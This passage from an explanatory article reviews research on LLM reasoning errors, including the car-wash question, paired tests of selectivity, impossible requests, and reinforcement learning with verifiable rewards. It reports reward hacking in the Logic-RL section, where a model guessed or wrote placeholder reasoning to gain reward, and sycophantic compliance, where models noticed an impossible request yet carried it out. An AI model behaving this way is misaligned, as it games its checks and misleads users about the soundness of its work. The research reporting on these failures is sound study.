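People also disagreed about whether the test still worked once it was famous. IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky argued in the company's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* that such examples stop working after they appear on Reddit: "It's been learned." Some users likewise thought that companies quickly fix popular examples but not the underlying weakness. One reported that ChatGPT still recommended walking to a boat wash 50 metres away to have a yacht cleaned. Another objected that this version is ambiguous because the yacht might already be in the water beside the boat wash.

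There is little evidence of a general fix. In Opper's later poll, 22 models still failed the question in its original wording. Perplexity's Sonar Pro answered correctly, but it called the question the "car wash test" and cited web pages about it. It could have found the published answer by searching, without any new training.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a clearer case of a model succeeding without being retrained on the question. It answered correctly in every run of Opper's test, which appeared four days after Kevin's post, leaving Anthropic little time to retrain it. In Li and colleagues' later test, it also recognised the unstated requirement in almost all of 100 new scenarios.

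### Right answers for the wrong reason

When asked whether someone washing their car should walk or drive to the car wash, a model can answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it tends to recommend driving in any question of this kind. Li and colleagues distinguished these explanations by removing the need for the car. If the user is going to buy a gift card, walking is fine, and a model that still recommends driving hasn't taken the purpose of the trip into account.

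They wrote 100 pairs of such questions. In each pair, a small edit reversed the better choice. For instance, replacing a couch with a lamp meant the user could carry the object. Five people independently judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the right action. They then asked ten models each question seven times.

For each model, they calculated:

selectivity = (share choosing the more demanding action when it is necessary) − (share choosing it when it is unnecessary)

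A model that always recommends driving correctly answers every question where driving is necessary, but its selectivity is 0. A perfect model has a selectivity of 1.

| | Chose the demanding action when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
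| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first among the ten models when the requirement applied, but fourth when both versions were counted. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to match the human score. That score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same people's judgements to choose the questions.

The models had particular trouble when an object had to be at the destination, as the car does. Together, the ten models chose the right action in 73% of such cases, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of requirement. The weakness extended beyond the question that had spread online. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose to drive only 46% of the time.

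In another experiment, the researchers varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They measured how strongly seven open models preferred each answer:

score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. The score fell as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. If the need to bring the car determined the answer, the score would have been negative at every distance. Having to wash the car lowered the score by roughly the same amount at every distance, but six of the models still preferred walking for short trips and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and three kilometres.

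The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but its curve had the same shape. It favoured walking only weakly even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. In Opper's test, which also required a reason, the same model was right in only one of ten runs, so its success apparently depended on how testers asked the question.

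Attempted remedies also need to be tested with paired questions. Li and colleagues tested four models with three extra instructions, such as listing the conditions necessary for the goal. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, and the gain was small. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions barely changed its answers when the requirement applied, but made it more likely to impose the requirement when it didn't apply.

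A model that grades answers can make the same error. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 about the requirement and asked it to grade answers to questions that didn't have it, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without that information, its grades matched the known results every time. Using such a grader to supply preferences would teach a chat model to recommend driving for every trip.

### Noticing a problem and carrying on

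The car wash question offers two choices, one of which is right. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) instead tested 12 models on requests that were impossible to carry out as described. One kind asks for help carrying water in a slotted spoon, and another asks for help preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. Each request includes numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. To pass, a model had to point out the problem without also supplying a plan that ignored it.

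Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of 1,145 requests. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and eight of the 12 models passed less than 30%. The researchers rewrote requests until a strong model failed them and kept the versions it failed, so these scores don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. Alexander's choice of questions that older models had failed also affected the scores in that test.

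Performance also depends heavily on the format of the prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity in Li and colleagues' test but passed only 14.4% of these requests, ranking tenth out of 12. A question with two options makes the choice explicit, whereas a model given a request for a schedule or a cost estimate has to check the task itself before starting it.

Some models noticed the problem but carried out the request anyway, GLM-5.1 in 44% of its answers and Kimi-K2 in 42%. Wu and colleagues call this sycophantic compliance, because the model goes along with the user despite recognising that the request is impossible. They took such answers from four models and asked each model about the underlying fact without the task. Each model identified the problem and explained it correctly more than 90% of the time.

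The researchers concluded that the models have the necessary common sense but fail to use it. This is convincing for the answers they retested, but those answers came from models that had already shown they noticed the problem. The experiment can't establish that a model had the same knowledge when it missed the problem altogether.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found a similar gap between noticing a requirement and acting on it. The paper tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car wash question with a reasoning scheme called STAR. The model was right in all 100 runs of a follow-up check when its instructions contained only STAR, but in only six of 20 runs when STAR was part of a longer set of instructions for a commercial product. It mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash in seven of those 20 runs, but only two of the seven ended with a clear recommendation to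 drive.

In these results, the best models available by mid-2026 handled most unstated requirements when offered two choices, but they often applied those requirements where they weren't needed and missed many problems in requests written to mislead them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 probably understate what the best models could do by the end of 2026.

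### Why these tests can't credit or blame preference training

These tests measure models only after every stage of training. GPT-5 answered the car wash question correctly seven times out of ten, but GPT-5.1 never did. Outsiders can't tell which stage changed between the two models, as with OpenAI's 2023 updates to GPT-4.

Even differences between models of the same generation may come from something other than preference training. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 answered the question correctly eight times out of ten, and the version without reasoning never did. IBM's Chris Hay similarly told IBM that the models that failed were usually small or had "thinking" switched off. This suggests that writing out the reasoning helps, and both versions of Grok may have had the same preference training.

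The wrong answer has at least two plausible origins. Ordinary text contains plenty of advice to walk short distances, so a base model could learn to recommend walking before anyone rates its answers. Raters may also like advice that sounds healthy and environmentally friendly, so preference training could strengthen the habit. Both explanations predict the same reply about saving fuel, so the reply alone doesn't show which stage of training taught the habit. Calling the answer sycophantic doesn't show this either, because the label only describes the model's behavior.

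Judging indirectly from the survey of 10,000 people, ratings of the car wash question itself would probably have helped. Suppose that raters preferred "drive" as often as those people chose it, and that a model answered "drive" 10% of the time before training. In the idealised calculation used for the lion puzzle, training on this one question would raise that to 22% with β = 1 and to over 99% with β = 0.1. Raters who compare two written answers might choose "drive" even more often, because the right answer explains why the car has to come along. The continued failures suggest that preference training seldom included such questions, or that what models learned from other questions didn't carry over.

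Running Li and colleagues' paired questions on matched checkpoints, such as those available for Tülu 3, could provide a more direct test. If selectivity rose between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, preference training would be partly responsible. If the model instead became more likely to choose "drive" in both versions of each question, its score on the original car wash question would improve even though its reasoning had not.

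## Did training on checkable answers remove the errors that ratings left?

In the earlier calculations, human ratings did the most damage when raters overlooked a broken rule. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses a program to check each answer, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however fluent it is. The method became popular after OpenAI released its first o1 models in 2024, and it accounts for a large part of the difference between reasoning models and earlier chat models. It has removed many errors of logic, but its effect on how well models follow instructions depends on whether the program checks that they were followed.

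### Training on knights and knaves

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave. Both halves of his statement would then be false, which would make the whole statement true, but a knave can't say anything true. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

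Training on this puzzle takes three steps:

1. The model writes several answers, each with some reasoning followed by a conclusion.
2. A program compares each conclusion with the known solution. Xie and colleagues gave 2 points for a right conclusion, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 if the program could not find one. Each answer also gained or lost a point for its format.
3. An algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

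Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, set out the arithmetic of the third step for GRPO, a widely used algorithm. (Xie and colleagues used a related one.) GRPO gives every answer a weight:

weight = (reward of this answer − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and two answers out of eight are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six of the eight are right, the weights become +0.58 and −1.73. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the puzzle.

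Like RLHF, RLVR therefore works only if the model sometimes produces a right answer. A model that solves the lion puzzle 30% of the time has about a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

### What a program's check changes

In the earlier example with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1), a small change in the raters' preferences determined whether the model ended up mostly right or almost always wrong. If a program instead gives 1 for a legal plan and 0 for an illegal one, regardless of how confident or familiar the goat-first plan sounds, the same formula makes the model right more than 99.9% of the time.

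But the program checks only what its author wrote it to check. It can check every move in a river crossing, but it usually checks only the conclusion of a knights and knaves puzzle. A puzzle with two islanders has only four possible conclusions, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, while a puzzle with eight islanders has 256 possible conclusions.

Xie and colleagues found that their model exploited gaps in the early scoring rules. It skipped the reasoning, guessed repeatedly, or wrote phrases like "thinking process here" instead of reasoning. They tightened the rules until they considered the reward nearly impossible to cheat.

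Even then, bad reasoning could earn a full reward. In a puzzle with five islanders, William says that he and Chloe are both knights. Xie and colleagues print an answer to this puzzle as an example of the careful reasoning that emerged in training. According to the answer, nothing can be determined about Chloe so far, and "therefore" William cannot be a knight because that would lead to a contradiction. William is indeed a knave, but the answer has not yet derived a contradiction. That takes two more steps, using what Chloe says about Lily and what Lily says about William. Because the conclusion is true, checking it can't detect the invalid inference.

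An older approach, process supervision, rewards the individual steps of a solution. Woodward and colleagues credit it to Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, and Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who had both hoped reinforcement learning would reduce hallucination, co-wrote the second paper. Process supervision can catch a right answer reached by faulty logic, but it usually needs a learned reward model to judge the steps, and that model can make mistakes that a program would not. Woodward and colleagues attribute most of the progress in mathematical reasoning so far to checking outcomes.

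### Large gains on logic puzzles

Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven islanders.

| Islanders in the puzzle | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (not in training) | 41% | 49% | 99% |
| 3 | 34% | 40% | 99% |
| 5 | 9% | 11% | 92% |
| 7 | 0% | 2% | 80% |
| 8 (not in training) | 0% | 1% | 67% |
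| Average, 2 to 8 | 14% | 19% | 89% |

The chat model averaged only five points more than the base model, while RLVR added 70. The comparison favors RLVR, because Alibaba trained its chat model for many purposes and Xie and colleagues trained theirs for one. The chat model was also a version for long texts, so the first two columns are not an exact match. Still, a model of this size could clearly learn to avoid such errors. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 37% on the same puzzles.

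When Xie and colleagues applied RLVR directly to the base model, its accuracy rose along almost the same curve as the chat model's, and the chat model ended only slightly ahead. The model didn't need earlier training as an assistant to learn to solve these puzzles, and that training didn't hinder learning much.

They also tested altered puzzles, changing one islander's statement or the order of the statements. Their memorisation score is the model's accuracy on the training puzzles multiplied by the share of solved puzzles it gets wrong after a change. A model that solves 90% of the originals and fails on 20% of those once altered scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. With RLVR, accuracy on new puzzles rose while this score hardly increased or fell. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers raised the score quickly but improved accuracy only slightly.

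This is good evidence that the model learned more than a list of answers. It is weaker evidence about the lion puzzle, where the model may repeat a solution that is common on the web even if it breaks the puzzle's rules. A program generated the knights-and-knaves puzzles, so none of them had a well-known answer that could mislead the model.

Some of the skill carried over to mathematics. The model's score rose by 125% on AIME, a difficult American competition, and by 38% on the easier AMC. These gains are relative to the starting scores, so the AIME score must have started below 45%.

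Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FINEREASON*, trained models on the intermediate steps of puzzles such as Sudoku. The models had to judge whether a half-finished puzzle could still be solved, a task called state checking, and choose the next move, which could mean taking back the last one. Both skills are relevant to constraint violations, since a solver that notices a broken rule can go back and change its plan.

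Before any such training, GPT-4o judged half-finished Sudokus correctly 52.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 81.0%. Training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO on equal amounts of puzzle and mathematics data raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 79.7% to 87.4%. Training on mathematics alone raised it to 82.3%. On MATH, a harder test, adding the puzzles improved the score by less than a point (71.4% against 70.7% with mathematics alone).

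In a smaller model, GSM8K scores rose from 74.8% to 77.4% as the share of unsolvable positions among the puzzles increased from 20% to 80%. Practice at recognising dead ends therefore seems to have helped with ordinary arithmetic problems. But the researchers capped answers at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so part of the gain may have come from learning to finish within that limit.

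### Rules that were not in the question

When people examined o1's errors in state checking, the most common kind, at 39%, was misinterpreting the information given. For example, o1 assigned Joey the $125 cake even though, according to one clue, the chocolate cake, Joey's cake and the $125 cake were three different cakes. Other errors came from applying constraints that did not exist.

*Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) studied such invented constraints in graph colouring. The task is to colour a set of points so that no two connected points share a colour. The prompt lists every connection. In a second version, the points are people choosing shirts for a party, and nobody wants to match a friend.

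On problems with four points and two colours, the six reasoning models made almost no mistakes. The worst, OpenAI's o3-mini at its lowest reasoning effort, made five errors in 315 attempts. On problems with eight points and four colours, the models differed widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on more than 10% of the solvable problems in the plain version and more than 20% in the party version. At its highest effort, o3-mini made no errors in 2,500 attempts at the plain version and two in 2,500 at the party version.

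Most of the errors were claims that a solvable problem was impossible, often made because the model's written reasoning included connections that were not on the list. In the plain version, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly answered "impossible" 39 times, and 33 of those answers would have been right if the invented connections had been real. For xAI's Grok 3 Mini at low effort, this was true of only 17 of 143 such answers, so invented connections can't explain every error of this kind.

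A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that relied only on the answers. They had noticed that models most often invented a connection between the last two points on the list, so they generated solvable problems in which those two points were unconnected but connecting them would make the problem impossible. Error rates rose for almost every model, which is strong evidence that the invented connection caused the wrong answers.

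RLVR probably did not create this error. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes GPT-4 making much the same error when it checked finished colourings, typically by picking two points with the same colour and claiming that they were connected when they weren't. Heyman and Zylberberg's earlier work found that reasoning models were much better at graph colouring than older chat models, so training on checkable answers seems to have made errors rarer without removing this one. The explanation in gniv's lion-puzzle answer likewise included a rule that was not in the question.

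These reasoning models all date from early 2025 or earlier. Newer ones would probably make as many errors only on larger graphs. When Heyman and Zylberberg moved to graphs with 12 points and six colours, the two strongest settings they had tested began to fail on up to a few percent of attempts, again mostly by calling solvable problems impossible.

### Fewer wrong answers, similar faults

In their physics experiment, published in October 2026, Woodward and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's errors before and after training it with RLVR on problems in quantum field theory. The model had to write its final formula as a short program, and a checker ran that program on several inputs and compared the results with the correct values.

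On the easiest set of test problems, average accuracy rose from 39.4% to 54.1%. On the 20 problems with the largest improvement, with 100 attempts at each, wrong attempts fell from 1,378 to 480, or from 69% to 24%. A language model sorted the major errors in those wrong attempts into factual, logical, mathematical and coding errors. Per wrong attempt, factual errors fell from 0.59 to 0.37, while the other three kinds stayed about as frequent.

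If RLVR reduced wrong attempts by 65% and each wrong attempt still contains as many logical errors as before, the total number of logical errors in wrong attempts also fell by about 65%. The steady rate per wrong attempt shows only that logical errors did not decline faster than wrong attempts, not that RLVR left the model's logic unchanged.

The "factual" category included misreading the problem and contradicting an earlier result, as well as misremembered physics. The first two can be constraint violations. The errors that declined most therefore included some elementary ones, but the study doesn't separate them from errors of knowledge.

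Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's correct solutions had a similar effect, so the pattern is not specific to RLVR. On the 20 problems that it improved most, wrong attempts fell from 1,499 to 493, while logical errors per wrong attempt went from 0.28 to 0.30. The two methods differed more on unfamiliar problems adapted from research papers, where RLVR raised accuracy from 19.1% to 25.0% and supervised fine-tuning raised it only to 19.5%.

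The count of wrong attempts is more reliable than the categories, because a program checked the answers while a language model assigned the categories. When the researchers tried a longer list of categories, the labels often changed from one run to the next, and human experts found that the alternatives were often equally valid. The researchers cut the list to four to reduce this uncertainty. Because they chose the most improved problems, their results also exaggerate the overall gain. They analysed only wrong attempts, so they could not tell how often a right answer depended on an invalid step.

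### Teaching models to obey instructions

A program can also check instructions about form, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The most popular test of this, IFEval, uses 25 types of constraint, and by 2025 even some small models scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on those 25 types. They wrote a new test, IFBench, with 58 other types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

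Some of the new constraints are harder, so overfitting does not explain the whole drop. But training on the 25 familiar types raised IFEval scores and made much less difference on IFBench, which supports the suspicion of overfitting.

In matched checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, DPO raised the score on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints, from 72.8% to 81.1%. It raised the score on IFBench, which tests new constraints, only from 20.7% to 25.5%, so most of those were still unmet. When Pyatkin and colleagues applied RLVR to the DPO checkpoint, training on the familiar constraints and 29 new ones that were not in IFBench, the scores rose to 92.2% on IFEval and about 45% on IFBench.

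They also compared DPO with RLVR on the same prompts, using the same programs to check the answers. Each DPO pair contained an answer that satisfied every constraint and an answer that broke at least one.

| Starting checkpoint | Test | After further DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | IFEval | 76.9% | 85.8% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | IFEval | 79.7% | 89.7% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | IFBench | 25.2% | 28.6% |
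| Tülu 3 after DPO | IFBench | 29.3% | 30.6% |

A program chose the preferred answers here, so no human rater could have missed a violation. RLVR still did better, so raters' mistakes are not the only weakness of preference training. One likely reason is that DPO trained on a fixed set of answers from other models, while RLVR kept scoring the model's own latest attempts.

But the advantage was small on the unfamiliar constraints. IFBench has 300 prompts, so the differences amount to about ten prompts in one comparison and four in the other, and chance could produce differences that small.

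Training the model only to follow instructions lowered the general quality of its answers. The question in one prompt was how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and the response had to include at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and several unrelated keywords. The trained model repeated the keywords over and over and never addressed the question about flowers. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

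Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward model trained on preferences to raise or lower the reward for answers that met at least some of the constraints. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFBench fell back to 30%. The reward model can give a low score to a useless list of keywords, which the constraint checker could not, so the two kinds of reward partly correct each other's faults.

### Better at mathematics, worse at following orders

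In 2025, many reasoning models did badly on such instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, created MathIF, a test of 420 prompts that each add one to three checkable constraints to a mathematics problem, and ran 23 open reasoning models on it. The best, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints in 50.7% of its answers. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved 67.6% of the problems but met all the constraints in only 15.5% of its answers.

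These scores alone don't show that training for reasoning made the models worse at following instructions. Fu and colleagues also compared chat and reasoning models built on the same base model, and the reasoning models scored lower on IFEval and on another instruction-following test, FollowBench. They report that both supervised training on long reasoning and reinforcement learning made models worse at following instructions, especially when answers grew longer. Limiting the length of the reasoning reversed some of this decline but reduced accuracy in mathematics.

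Their explanation is that long reasoning puts more text between the instruction and the final answer, which makes the model less likely to follow the instruction. This may be part of the reason, but Pyatkin and colleagues' results suggest that long reasoning isn't harmful in itself. They trained three base models to reason at length before answering and rewarded them for meeting constraints. Two of them reached about 54% on IFBench, higher than any of the chat models given the same kind of training.

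The difference in rewards explains both sets of results more simply. If a program checks only the answer to a mathematics problem, a solution in capital letters gets the same reward as one in the lowercase letters the user requested, so training does nothing to preserve the model's habit of following such instructions. If the program checks only the constraints, the model can get the full reward without solving the problem. One of the base models that reached 54% on IFBench scored only 15.3% on GSM8K.

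The models in both studies are now several generations old, and developers can combine the two kinds of check, so these models' scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. But the underlying problem remains for any instruction that nobody has written a program to check.

### New ability or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them solve familiar ones more often. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than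 its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

They concluded that RLVR makes a model's existing correct reasoning more likely but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Because a model with 128 attempts may guess the right number, they read the reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25.

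However, in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RLVR to copies saved along the way. In one early copy, single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 2% to 18%, and the chance of success in 32 attempts also rose substantially. When they applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first, RLVR still improved single-attempt accuracy but slightly lowered the chance of success in 32 attempts. They suggest that the narrowing comes from doing RLVR after SFT, because the model has already seen solutions and explores less.

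That explanation does not fit all of the earlier evidence. In their mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues also applied RLVR to base models without a separate SFT stage and still saw the narrowing. The two studies used very different base models, and those in the earlier study may already have been trained on many worked solutions. Yue and colleagues' curves also often crossed only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so a test that stops at 32 could miss the crossing. The later study shows that RLVR can widen what a small, lightly trained model can do in a realistic number of attempts, but not that it does the same for large models.

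This dispute matters more for unsolved research problems than for elementary errors. GPT-4, for example, could already solve the lion puzzle sometimes and mainly lacked reliability. If Yue and colleagues are right, RLVR suits such errors because it can turn an occasional right answer into the usual one. The problems it makes the model stop solving would mostly be ones the model rarely solved before.

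If Bansal and colleagues are right about larger models too, RLVR could also correct errors that a model makes almost every time. The gains on seven-person puzzles, from 2% to 80%, fit either view, because a model with a 2% chance of solving a puzzle will succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 92% of the time.

On either view, the training so far has left models less reliable than their abilities would allow. Yue and colleagues tested six RLVR algorithms, and in every case the trained model's average accuracy was far below the share of problems that the base model could solve within 256 attempts. The physics model shows the same gap on a smaller scale. After RLVR, it solved 71.5% of the easiest problems at least once in five attempts, but only 54.1% of its individual attempts were right.
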